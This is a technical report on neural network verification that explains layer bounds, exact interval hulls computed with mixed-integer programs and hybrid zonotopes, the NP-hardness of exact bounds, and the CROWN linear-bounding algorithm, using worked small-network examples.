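# Exact interval hulls and CROWN bounds for ReLU layers in neural network verification

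## What layer bounds are and why verifiers need them

Neural network verification means proving statements about what a trained neural network computes. Testing checks one input at a time, but a proof must cover every input in a set that is nearly always infinite. The networks in this report alternate between weighted sums and the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. To prove anything about such a network, a verifier usually starts by finding layer bounds, which are lower and upper limits on the number that can enter each ReLU. The verifier's speed and how much it can prove depend largely on how it computes these bounds.

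The field has held a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020, and thirteen tools took part in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the best of them compute bounds on GPUs and split a problem into cases when the bounds are too loose to settle it.

### The verification problem

A verification task consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property that the outputs should have. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) calls the input condition the precondition and the output condition the postcondition. A counterexample is an input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. The verifier should either prove that no counterexample exists or produce one.

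The most studied property is robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. For example, MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each image has 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. If a network labels one of these images as a 7, the precondition allows any image whose pixels are each within 0.1 of the original's, and the postcondition requires the label to remain 7. A counterexample would be an allowed image that gets a different label.

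Attack algorithms are good at finding such pictures by following the network's gradient, but a failed attack does not prove that none exist. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared a strong attack with their verifier on a classifier with 400 ReLUs. The attack showed that the network fails on at least 9.03% of test images under perturbations of up to 0.1. The verifier, which resolved every image, showed that the true figure is 9.74%.

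Some control problems have few inputs, but their preconditions cover a whole region of situations rather than the surroundings of one recorded case. ACAS Xu, for example, is a family of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network scores five possible advisories, and the aircraft follows the one with the lowest score. One property that Albarghouthi discusses applies when the aircraft is fast and the intruder is slow and more than 55,947 feet away. The score for doing nothing should then stay below 1,500, so that the system does not overreact to a distant aircraft. The cersyve benchmark in the competition goes further, requiring its properties to hold everywhere in a bounded state space, though it has only two to six input dimensions.

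Both kinds of task can often take the same mathematical form. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) notes that one can append the property to the network as an extra layer, which leaves a single output number to optimize. Verification then means checking whether the largest value of that number, over all allowed inputs, is at most some threshold. This would be easy if the network contained only weighted sums, but the ReLUs make it hard.

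### Pre-activations, hulls and unstable neurons

A ReLU takes a pre-activation z and outputs a post-activation a = ReLU(z). The numbers l and u are sound bounds on z if l ≤ z ≤ u for every allowed input. Sound bounds need not be close to the values z takes.

One example is the one-neuron network max(0, 2x+1) from Albarghouthi's book. For x in [−1, 1], the pre-activation 2x+1 ranges from −1 to 3. The bounds [−1, 3] and [−2, 5] are both sound, but [0, 3] are not, because x = −1 gives −1. Sound bounds are tighter the closer they are to the true minimum and maximum, so [−1, 3] are as tight as possible.

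The pre-activations of a layer with n neurons form an n-dimensional vector, and the set of vectors the network can produce may have a complicated shape. The interval hull of this set is the smallest axis-aligned box that contains it, so its limits in each coordinate are the true minimum and maximum. Even this box can contain many vectors that the network never produces. For example, if two pre-activations are always equal and range from 0 to 1, their possible values form a diagonal line segment, but the interval hull is the whole unit square.

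Computing the exact hull requires solving two optimization problems per neuron, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks via Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2026) call this intractable for wide layers and instead use bounds from CROWN, a fast method that bounds each neuron by linear functions of the network's input.

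Bounds matter because they can determine the sign of a neuron's pre-activation z. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns z over the whole input set. If u ≤ 0, it always returns zero. In either case the neuron is stable, and the verifier can replace it with a linear function without losing precision. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable and the verifier has to allow for both behaviors. Whether a neuron counts as unstable depends on the computed bounds as well as on the neuron. A neuron whose pre-activation actually ranges over [0.2, 3] counts as unstable under the bounds [−0.5, 4], even though its ReLU always returns z. Sufficiently tight bounds would show that it is stable.

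With U unstable neurons there are up to 2^U combinations of behaviors, and in the worst case an exact method may have to check all of them. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that stabilizing ten neurons therefore divides the worst case by 2^10 (1,024). In practice, the search is much smaller than the worst case. Tjeng and colleagues tested two MNIST classifiers with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, but different training. On the network trained for provable robustness, an average of 121 ReLUs per image remained unstable, and verification took 3.5 seconds. The solver explored fewer than two nodes of its search tree on average, far below 2^121. On the network trained only against attacks, 546 remained unstable and verification took 136 seconds. The total number of ReLUs can't explain the difference, since it was the same for both networks. The number of unstable neurons probably explains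 only part of it, because the bounds also ruled out fewer rival labels on the slower network.

### Sound, exact and complete results

These three words are easy to confuse, partly because the literature does not use them consistently.

A verifier is sound if every property it certifies holds. Sound bounds give this guarantee because they contain the true range of outputs, so any property that holds across the wider range also holds across the true one. The exact bounds on a layer are its interval hull, and the exact reachable set of a network is the set of all outputs it can produce from the given inputs. Albarghouthi calls an encoding of a network "complete" when it adds no behavior that the network lacks, which is what "exact" means here.

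A complete verifier always proves the property or finds a counterexample if given enough time. An incomplete verifier may end in what *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state, in which the property is true but the bounds are too loose to prove it. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some questions open, although giving it longer lets it answer more of them. A complete verifier doesn't need exact bounds, because it can keep splitting the problem until loose bounds are good enough.

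### From an exact encoding to the triangle relaxation

A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, is a linear optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here they take the value 0 or 1, and each one records which way an unstable ReLU behaves. For a neuron with bounds l < 0 < u, Tjeng and colleagues use constraints that, with δ for the binary variable, read:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ uδ,  a ≤ z − l(1 − δ),  δ ∈ {0, 1}

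If δ = 0, then a = 0, and the constraint a ≥ z allows only z ≤ 0. If δ = 1, then a = z, and a ≥ 0 allows only z ≥ 0. Together, the two cases reproduce the ReLU exactly. Stable neurons need no binary variable. The weighted sums are already linear, so if linear constraints also describe the input set, the whole verification problem becomes one MILP. The time needed to solve it can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables.

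The LP relaxation keeps every constraint except the last, which it loosens to:

0 ≤ δ ≤ 1

The relaxed problem is a linear program, which is much easier to solve. Its constraints allow all the neuron values the network can produce, along with some it cannot, so its maximum output is at least as large as the true maximum. If this maximum is below the threshold, the property holds. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) therefore treats the strength of the relaxation as crucial for avoiding false negatives, which are true properties that the verifier fails to prove.

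For a single neuron it is easy to see what the relaxation permits. The constraint a ≤ uδ requires δ to be at least a/u, while a ≤ z − l(1 − δ) requires δ to be at most (z − l − a)/(−l). A suitable δ exists only if the lower of these limits does not exceed the upper one. Rearranging that condition removes δ altogether and leaves the triangle relaxation:

max(0, z) ≤ a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

ReLU(z) is never below 0 or z, and never above the straight line that joins its values at l and u. On a graph of a against z, these inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). For a neuron taken alone, this triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between its bounds. When z is a weighted sum of other bounded variables, extra constraints can shrink the region.

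For the neuron max(0, z) with z = 2x+1 and bounds [−1, 3] on z, the upper line is 3(z+1)/4. At z = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 0.75. The triangle's area is −lu/2, or 1.5 here. With the looser bounds [−2, 5], it would be 5. CROWN simplifies the triangle further by keeping the upper line but replacing the two lower edges with a single line αz, where α is any number from 0 to 1, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) sets out.

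### Three uses of layer bounds

The same pair of numbers can enter a verifier's work in three places.

Layer bounds can serve as constants in an exact encoding. In the MILP above, l and u appear as coefficients, so the program can't be written without them. The same is true of the hybrid zonotopes that Zhang and Xu use, which are sets described by continuous and two-valued variables under linear equations. Each unstable ReLU adds one two-valued variable, four continuous variables and three equations to the description, and the bounds determine which ReLUs count as unstable. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, also works this way on smaller networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, it combines a mixed-integer formulation with layer bounds from α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that tunes the slopes α.

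Bounds can also fix the corners (l, 0) and (u, u) of a triangle relaxation, which determine the values the relaxed problem allows. The bounds on each layer depend on the relaxation of the layer before, so the choice of relaxation at an early layer affects all the later ones.

Finally, the bounds may be all the user needs. If the upper bound on the network's output is already below the threshold, the proof is finished. In control, an engineer may only want a box that is certain to contain the system's next state. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons predicts how a one-dimensional state changes. For starting states between −1 and 1, the tool returns two numbers that enclose every possible next state. Repeating the calculation from each new box encloses the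 states at later steps.

A verifier can use bounds in more than one of these ways in a single run. In the pipeline that Li and colleagues describe, the verifier first tries to prove the property from bounds alone. If that fails, it uses the bounds on the intermediate layers as the starting point for a complete search. Loose bounds can make verification slower, less precise or both, depending on how the verifier uses them.

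### The example network

A network with three ReLUs is enough to show how the methods differ. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1], and it computes:

| Step | Pre-activation | Post-activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First layer, neuron 1 | z1 = x1 + x2 | a1 = ReLU(z1) |
| First layer, neuron 2 | z2 = x1 − x2 | a2 = ReLU(z2) |
| Output | v = a1 + a2 − 2.5 | y = ReLU(v) |

The property to prove is y ≤ 0.1 for every input in the square.

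For the input x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.25, the network's first layer gives z1 = 0.75 and z2 = 0.25. Both are positive, so a1 + a2 = 1, v = −1.5 and y = 0. This input satisfies the property, but that doesn't show that the rest of the square does. A counterexample would need v > 0.1, which means a1 + a2 > 2.6.

A verifier needs bounds on z1, z2 and v. The first two are plain sums of the inputs. Tight bounds on v are harder to compute because z1 and z2 depend on the same two inputs, so a1 and a2 cannot vary independently. The more of this dependence a method keeps, the tighter its bounds on v are.

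## Computing the exact interval hull with mixed-integer programs

A tool computes exact interval hulls one layer at a time, starting from the input, because each layer's mixed-integer programs use the bounds on the earlier layers.

### The first layer

When the input set is a box, the exact bounds on the first layer's pre-activations can be computed with arithmetic alone. Each pre-activation is a weighted sum of the inputs, z = w1x1 + … + wmxm + b, and each input varies independently between its own limits. The sum is largest when inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits. The box contains such an input, so the network can reach this maximum. Swapping the limits gives the minimum.

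This calculation is interval arithmetic, which bounds each layer using only the previous layer's box. Tjeng and colleagues note that it is optimal for the first layer because the network's inputs are independent. In the example network, it gives exact bounds of [−2, 2] for both z1 and z2.

If linear constraints relate the inputs to each other, so that the input set is not a box, computing each first-layer bound requires solving a linear program. It has no binary variables because no ReLU comes before the first layer.

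### Later layers

From the second layer on, a neuron's inputs are no longer independent, so interval arithmetic usually gives bounds that are too wide. The exact procedure for a later layer k is:

1. Write constraints for every ReLU in layers 1 to k − 1: a = z or a = 0 for a stable neuron, and the first section's four inequalities, with their binary variable, for an unstable one.
2. For each neuron in layer k, minimize its pre-activation subject to these constraints, and then maximize it. The two results are the neuron's exact bounds.
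3. Use the new bounds to decide which neurons in layer k are unstable, and move on to layer k + 1.

The usual name for the four inequalities is the big-M encoding. Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, use an equivalent form that makes the mechanism easier to see. They split the pre-activation into a positive part a and a negative part s, so that z = a − s, and require:

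a ≥ 0,  s ≥ 0,  a ≤ uδ,  s ≤ −l(1 − δ),  δ ∈ {0, 1}

As before, δ = 1 means the ReLU is on, so s = 0. When δ = 0, s is the size of the negative value that the ReLU replaces with 0. Substituting a − z for s gives back the original inequalities.

The M stands for a large constant that switches a constraint off. For example, when δ = 1, a ≤ uδ becomes a ≤ u, which excludes nothing if u is a sound upper bound. If u is too small, the constraint excludes some of the network's real behavior.

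Bounds that are too wide leave the optimum unchanged but weaken the LP relaxation, which tends to slow the solver. Tjeng and colleagues note that several earlier verifiers replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. For a neuron with bounds [−1, 3], this gives [−3, 3]. At z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0, the relaxation then allows values up to 1.5 instead of 0.75.

The program for a neuron in layer k can leave out the other neurons in layer k and all later layers. Grimstad and Andersson explain that this gives the same bounds as encoding the whole network, provided nothing restricts the outputs. They were interested in restricted outputs because they embed networks in larger optimization problems, such as planning oil production. A limit on the output can rule out some inputs and so narrow the ranges of earlier neurons, but only programs that include the later layers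 can produce these tighter bounds.

In an experiment on ten randomly initialized networks with three inputs and hidden layers of 20, 20 and 10 neurons, the exact programs gave tighter bounds than two methods that need less computation. The average distance between lower and upper bounds was 3.66 with interval arithmetic, 1.94 with the LP relaxation and 1.26 with the exact programs.

### The exact hull of the example network

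Both first-layer neurons have bounds [−2, 2], so both are unstable and the program for v has two binary variables. The upper bound on v is the solution to:

maximize a1 + a2 − 2.5

subject to z1 = x1 + x2,  z2 = x1 − x2,  −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,  −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1,

and, for i = 1 and 2,  ai ≥ 0,  ai ≥ zi,  ai ≤ 2δi,  ai ≤ zi + 2(1 − δi),  δi ∈ {0, 1}

For the lower bound, the tool minimizes the same expression under the same constraints. Once δ1 and δ2 have fixed values, everything left is linear, and with only four combinations it is easy to check them all by hand:

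| δ1 | δ2 | Inputs in this case | a1 + a2 | Range of a1 + a2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | x1 ≤ −\|x2\| | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 + x2 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x2 ≤ −\|x1\| | x1 − x2 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 1 | x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 2x1 | 0 to 2 |

The exact range of a1 + a2 is [0, 2], so v lies in [−2.5, −0.5]. The last ReLU is therefore always off, so y = 0 for every allowed input, which proves that y ≤ 0.1.

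Interval arithmetic can't prove this because it uses only the separate ranges of a1 and a2, both [0, 2]. It therefore includes the case a1 = a2 = 2, where v = 1.5. That case would require x1 + x2 = 2 and x1 − x2 = 2, so x1 would be 2, which is outside the input square.

### Two programs per neuron

A layer of n neurons takes 2n programs because each program either minimizes or maximizes one expression. Combining several neurons into one objective does not work, since they usually reach their extremes at different inputs. In the example, z1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and z2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1). Maximizing their sum, 2x1, could return the input (1, 0), where both are 1.

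All 2n programs for a layer can run in parallel, because they have the same constraints on the earlier layers and none depends on another's result. The layers have to be processed in order, because the programs for layer k + 1 use the bounds computed for layer k. With unlimited machines, the total time would be the sum of the slowest program's time in each layer. A tool could process the layers in parallel by taking the earlier bounds from a faster method. The programs would still give exact answers, but they would have looser constants and probably more binary variables.

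The programs also get bigger with depth, because a program for layer k has one binary variable for each unstable neuron in the earlier layers. In a network with ten unstable neurons per layer, each program has 10 binary variables at the second layer and 50 at the sixth, so the worst-case number of on/off combinations rises from about a thousand to about 10^15.

Exact bounds on the post-activations follow from those on the pre-activations, without solving another 2n programs. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so if a pre-activation has exact bounds l and u, the post-activation has exact bounds ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems With Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency*, use this shortcut because their method needs both sets of bounds.

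### Why even one exact bound is hard

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the exponential worst case. According to *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that reachability in a ReLU network is NP-complete when linear constraints describe the input and output sets. Sälzer and Lange later fixed some issues in the proof, mainly to do with representing real numbers.

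The reachability problem is to decide whether any allowed input produces an output in a given region. If we know the exact maximum of an output, we can tell whether it can reach a value such as 5. Computing exact bounds is therefore NP-hard, because reachability is, and no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP.

Such a proof works by building a network whose maximum reveals the answer to a logic problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "p or q or not r". The simple version below gives each of the n logical variables an input x between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false.

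For each variable x, the network computes t = ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − x). This is the distance from x to 1/2, so it is at most 1/2 and equals 1/2 only when x is 0 or 1.

For each clause, the network computes a penalty c. The clause "p or q or not r" gives c = ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)). When each input is 0 or 1, the penalty is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.

A neuron in the second layer then adds up all the values of t and subtracts all the penalties. Its pre-activation is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every penalty is zero, which means that the inputs satisfy all the clauses. So the exact upper bound on this neuron is n/2 if the clauses have a solution, and lower otherwise.

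The network is small, with two ReLUs per variable and one per clause. The problem is therefore hard even with a single layer of ReLUs before the neuron and a box as the input set. This is a worst-case result, and the fast solve times in the first section suggest that trained networks are often much easier.

### The same hull from a hybrid zonotope

In control, the user often wants the whole set of states a system can reach, because the next time step starts from that set. The hybrid zonotope is one way to describe it. A set Z is a hybrid zonotope if it has the form:

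Z = { c + Gξ + Hβ :  −1 ≤ ξj ≤ 1,  βj ∈ {−1, 1},  Aξ + Bβ = d }

Here the fixed vector c is the center. The columns of G are the continuous generators, each multiplied by a coefficient ξj that can take any value between −1 and 1. The columns of H are the binary generators, each multiplied by a coefficient βj that is either −1 or 1. The coefficients must also satisfy the linear equations Aξ + Bβ = d, which rule out some combinations.

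Fixing the signs β leaves a convex set called a constrained zonotope. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes a hybrid zonotope with nb binary generators as a union of 2^nb constrained zonotopes, one for each combination of signs, some of which may be empty.

For example, the one-dimensional set of numbers ξ + 2β has one generator of each kind and no equations. Setting β = −1 gives [−3, −1], and setting β = 1 gives [1, 3]. The set is the union of these two intervals, so its interval hull is [−3, 3], which includes the gap between them.

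To find the hull in general, a tool takes each coordinate i in turn and minimizes and maximizes:

ci + Giξ + Hiβ

where Gi and Hi are the i-th rows of G and H, and ξ and β obey the constraints in the definition. The objective and the equations are linear and each βj takes one of two values, so this is again a mixed-integer program. (Substituting βj = 2δj − 1 turns it into the usual 0-or-1 form.) An n-dimensional set takes 2n of them.

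When the set holds the possible pre-activations of a layer, these programs are the big-M programs in different notation. Each binary generator that comes from an earlier ReLU indicates whether that ReLU is on or off. Both formulations describe the same set of vectors, so they give the same minimum and maximum for each neuron, although a solver may be faster on one than the other.

In a control system, the programs grow with the number of time steps as well as with network depth, because the controller network runs again at every step. Ortiz and colleagues give every neuron, stable or not, a binary generator, and show that a network with N neurons adds N binary generators per step. For a controller with 100 neurons, the set after five steps has 500 more binary generators than the starting set.

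### How the reachability algorithms used exact hulls

In their 2023 conference paper *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu give an algorithm that applies each layer's weights to the current set and then finds every neuron's exact range with mixed-integer programs. A neuron that is never negative passes through unchanged. If a neuron can take both signs, the algorithm splits the set where the neuron's value is zero, sets that value to zero in the negative part, and joins the two parts again.

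This was quick on small problems. Computing two steps of a double integrator, a standard two-state test system, took 0.146 seconds in total with a three-layer controller. One step of a four-state vehicle model with a two-layer controller took 0.062 seconds. But each cut could double the size of the description, so in the worst case its size grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

Later that year, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) reduced this to linear growth by using a single range large enough to cover every neuron instead of computing hulls. As a result, the method needs a binary generator for every neuron, including the stable ones.

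The 2024 paper reintroduced exact hulls to identify stable neurons, which need no binary generator, and to find neurons with similar ranges so that the algorithm could shrink the network. For each layer of n neurons, the algorithm solves 2n mixed-integer programs to compute the hull of the pre-activations.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a ground robot with a four-dimensional state and a controller of 100 ReLU neurons. Computing the exact reachable sets for five time steps took 47.36 seconds on a desktop computer. The paper does not give the time for the hulls alone. Computing two bounds for each of the 100 neurons at each of the five steps requires about 1,000 programs, so if they ran one after another, each took at most 47 milliseconds on average.

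Shrinking the network did not save time here. With the two looser settings, the reduced controllers had between 1 and 13 neurons, but the computation took 62.78 and 70.15 seconds. One likely reason is that the algorithm must bound every neuron in a layer before choosing which to remove, so the number of hull programs stays the same. It also solves an extra mixed-integer program per layer to make that choice.

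Zhang and Xu (2025) present the next version of the method in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*. They replace the mixed-integer programs, and so the exact hulls, with CROWN bounds computed on a GPU. They say this makes the method much more scalable without substantially affecting the accuracy of the reachable sets.

### Counting the programs for an image classifier

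The largest network in the 2025 paper shows why they changed. It classifies small color photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories, and has four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Exact hulls for these six layers would take the following programs:

| Layer | Neurons | Programs | Most binaries per program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32,768 | 65,536 | 0 |
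| 2 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 32,768 | 40,960 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 57,344 |
| 5 | 512 | 1,024 | 61,440 |
| 6 | 512 | 1,024 | 61,952 |
| Total | 62,464 | 124,928 | |

The last column assumes that every earlier neuron is unstable. In practice many are stable, particularly when the input box is small. In this test each pixel varies within its own interval, so the input set is a box and interval arithmetic gives the first layer's exact bounds. The remaining layers require solving 59,392 mixed-integer programs.

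These numbers are for one image. At one second per program, solving all the programs would take 16.5 hours on a single processor, and a robustness test usually covers hundreds of images. With CROWN, Zhang and Xu's entire calculation, including the reachable set, took an average of 3.19 seconds. The exact programs, solved one at a time, would need to average about 54 microseconds each to match that.

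Their method also removes neurons that have little effect on the next layer, which would shrink the programs but not reduce their number. At a perturbation radius of 0.001, it keeps 2,613 neurons in the first layer and no more than 251 in any other. A program for the sixth layer would then have at most 3,211 binary variables instead of 61,952. However, the programs would compute the hull of the reduced network, which allows some outputs the original can't produce.

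### Stopping a program early

A tool can limit the total solving time by setting a time limit for each program. The bounds can still be sound, as long as the tool uses the solver's proven bound on the optimum rather than the value of the best solution found so far.

While maximizing a pre-activation, a mixed-integer solver tracks two values. One is the value of the best solution found so far, which can't exceed the true maximum because it comes from a feasible setting of the variables. The other is the dual bound, which can't be lower than the true maximum because it comes from relaxations of the cases that are still open. The gap between the two values shrinks as the search continues, and when it reaches zero, both equal the true maximum.

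If time runs out before the solver finishes, the tool should use the dual bound. Grimstad and Andersson do this in their experiments and note that it keeps the bounds valid. The result may no longer be the interval hull, though, because the dual bound may be higher than any value the neuron can reach when maximizing, or lower when minimizing.

In the example network, with bounds [−2, 2], the relaxation allows each ai to be at most (zi + 2)/2. Adding the two limits gives a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The input (1, 0) gives an actual value of 2. If the solver stopped here, it would have established only that the maximum is between 2 and 3. The sound upper bound would then be 3, which gives v ≤ 0.5. This is too loose to prove y ≤ 0.1, and the last ReLU would count as unstable.

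Using 2 would have given the right answer here, but only because (1, 0) is one of the best inputs. If the solver had found only the input (0.5, 0.25) from the first section, its best solution would have been 1, and using that as the upper bound would have produced a false claim about the network.

If the tool is only checking whether a neuron is stable, it can stop maximizing as soon as the dual bound falls to zero or below, since the ReLU must then always be off. Tjeng and colleagues use a similar shortcut with faster bounding methods. They compute the upper bound first and skip the lower bound if the upper bound is not positive.

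## Computing CROWN bounds

CROWN bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the network's inputs. A short formula gives the extremes of a linear function over a box, so CROWN does not require solving mixed-integer programs. The bounds are sound but usually wider than the interval hull.

### What interval arithmetic ignores

Of the ways to bound a whole network, interval arithmetic takes the least computation. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, describe it as a chain of rules, one per operation, that turn bounds on an operation's inputs into bounds on its output. The previous section gave the rules for weighted sums and ReLUs. Interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as running the network twice, because the tool computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron instead of a single value.

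In the example network, interval arithmetic gives a1 + a2 ≤ 4, so v lies in [−2.5, 1.5], although its true maximum is −0.5.

Some of this looseness arises even without the ReLUs. Because x2 enters z1 with a plus sign and z2 with a minus sign, it cancels in the sum z1 + z2, which equals 2x1 and lies in [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic misses this cancellation because it adds the separate ranges of z1 and z2, which gives [−4, 4]. The next layer starts from a box that is already too wide, so the error tends to grow with depth.

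If the tool kept z1 and z2 as formulas in x1 and x2, the x2 terms would cancel. But each unstable ReLU splits a formula into two cases. CROWN avoids this split by replacing each unstable ReLU with one straight line above it and one below.

### The algorithm

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN for ReLU and several other activation functions. Suppose a tool already has sound bounds l and u on every pre-activation in the earlier layers. To find an upper bound on one neuron, the target, it does the following:

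1. Choose two lines for each earlier ReLU. For an unstable neuron, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l) and the lower line is αz, with α between 0 and 1. For a stable neuron, both lines are z or both are 0, which is exact.
2. Write the target's pre-activation as a weighted sum of the previous layer's post-activations. Replace each post-activation with its upper line if its coefficient is positive, and with its lower line if its coefficient is negative.
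3. Replace each pre-activation in the result with the weighted sum that defines it, and collect the terms. This step loses nothing.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, one layer at a time, until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Take the maximum of this linear function over the input set.

For a lower bound, the tool swaps the two lines in step 2 and takes the minimum in step 5. The coefficient's sign matters because a term such as −2a is largest when a is smallest, so an upper bound on −2a requires a lower bound on a.

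At the end of step 4 the tool has a bound of the form A1x1 + … + Amxm + d. If input i ranges over an interval with center ci and half-width ri, the maximum is:

d + Σ (Aici + |Ai|ri)

This is the first-layer calculation from the previous section, written as a single formula. For the minimum of the lower function, the plus sign before |Ai|ri becomes a minus.

Some robustness properties limit the total size of a perturbation instead of limiting each input separately. The input set is then a ball, ‖x − c‖p ≤ ε, where the p-norm measures the distance from the center c. Zhang and colleagues give the maximum as:

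d + A·c + ε‖A‖q,  where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. For example, suppose the coefficients are 3 and −4 and the radius is 0.1. If each input can move by 0.1 independently (p = ∞), the function can rise by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. In a Euclidean ball (p = 2), the best move is in the direction of the coefficient vector, and the function rises by 0.1 × √(3² + 4²) = 0.5. If the absolute changes must add up to at most 0.1 (p = 1), the best move changes only the input whose coefficient is largest in absolute value, and the function rises by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

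Only step 5 depends directly on the shape of the input set. The earlier bounds also depend on it, but they come from the same procedure. The method therefore works for any set over which a tool can optimize a linear function.

### One layer after another

Step 1 needs l and u for every earlier ReLU, because the upper line joins the ReLU's values at those two points. A tool therefore has to bound the second layer before the third.

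CROWN starts with the first layer, where there are no ReLUs to replace and the bounds are exact if the input region is a box. It then bounds each neuron in the second layer by substituting back to the input. These bounds determine the lines that replace the second layer's ReLUs, and those lines are used to bound the third layer. The process repeats for later layers, and each layer needs its own pass back to the input.

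### CROWN on the example network

In the example, each first-layer neuron has the upper line (z + 2)/2. Since a1 and a2 both have positive coefficients in v = a1 + a2 − 2.5, the upper bound uses the upper line for each:

a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + 2)/2 + (z2 + 2)/2 = (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2

This time x2 cancels. The maximum over the square is 3, so v ≤ 0.5, the same bound that the LP relaxation gave in the previous section.

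The lower bound uses the lower lines, with slopes α1 and α2:

a1 + a2 ≥ α1z1 + α2z2 = (α1 + α2)x1 + (α1 − α2)x2

The minimum of the right-hand side over the square is −2 times the larger slope. Setting both slopes to 0 gives the exact bound v ≥ −2.5, while setting both to 1 gives only v ≥ −4.5.

With slope 0, CROWN bounds v within [−2.5, 0.5], so it treats the last ReLU as unstable and does not prove y ≤ 0.1. No choice of lower slope improves the upper bound on v, because that bound does not use the lower lines.

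### Why the bounds are sound

The two lines must enclose the ReLU between l and u. The upper line joins the ReLU's points at l and u, and it never falls below the ReLU on that interval because the ReLU is convex. The lower line, αz, never rises above the ReLU if α is between 0 and 1, because then αz ≤ z when z is positive and αz ≤ 0 when z is negative. A slope of 1.5 would fail at z = 1, where the line's value is 1.5 and the ReLU's is 1.

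The rest of the proof is an induction over layers. The first layer's bounds are sound because they are exact. Now suppose the bounds on all layers before layer k are sound, and take any allowed input x. Every earlier pre-activation then lies between its l and u, so its ReLU lies between its two lines. Multiplying an inequality by a positive coefficient preserves it and multiplying by a negative one reverses it, which is why the choice of line follows the sign. Each replacement in step 2 can therefore only raise the value of the expression (or leave it unchanged), and step 3 does not alter it. At the end, the target's pre-activation at x is at most the linear function at x, which is at most the function's maximum over the input set. The same argument with the inequalities reversed covers the lower bound. ∎

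The induction requires only that the earlier bounds be sound, so they could come from interval arithmetic, a mixed-integer solver or any other sound method. It also assumes exact arithmetic, but real tools round their results. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) implements interval and CROWN-style bounds in the proof assistant Lean, which can check a bound certificate against a formal definition of the network.

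### A deeper network with negative weights

The example network has only one layer of ReLUs before v, and both coefficients there are positive. A slightly larger network from Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, shows the rest of the procedure. Its inputs are x1 in [−2, 2] and x2 in [−1, 3], and it computes:

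g1 = 2x1 + x2,  g2 = −3x1 + 4x2

h1 = 4ReLU(g1) − 2ReLU(g2),  h2 = 2ReLU(g1) + ReLU(g2)

f = −2ReLU(h1) + ReLU(h2)

Marzari and colleagues use interval arithmetic to bound the hidden layers, which gives [−5, 7] for g1, [−10, 18] for g2, [−36, 28] for h1 and [0, 32] for h2. Interval arithmetic alone would put f in [−56, 32].

For a lower bound on f, the tool begins at the output. The neuron h2 is stable, so ReLU(h2) = h2. The neuron h1 is unstable and its ReLU has the coefficient −2, so the lower bound needs its upper line, 0.4375h1 + 15.75:

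f ≥ −0.875h1 + h2 − 31.5

Substituting the definitions of h1 and h2 gives:

f ≥ −1.5ReLU(g1) + 2.75ReLU(g2) − 31.5

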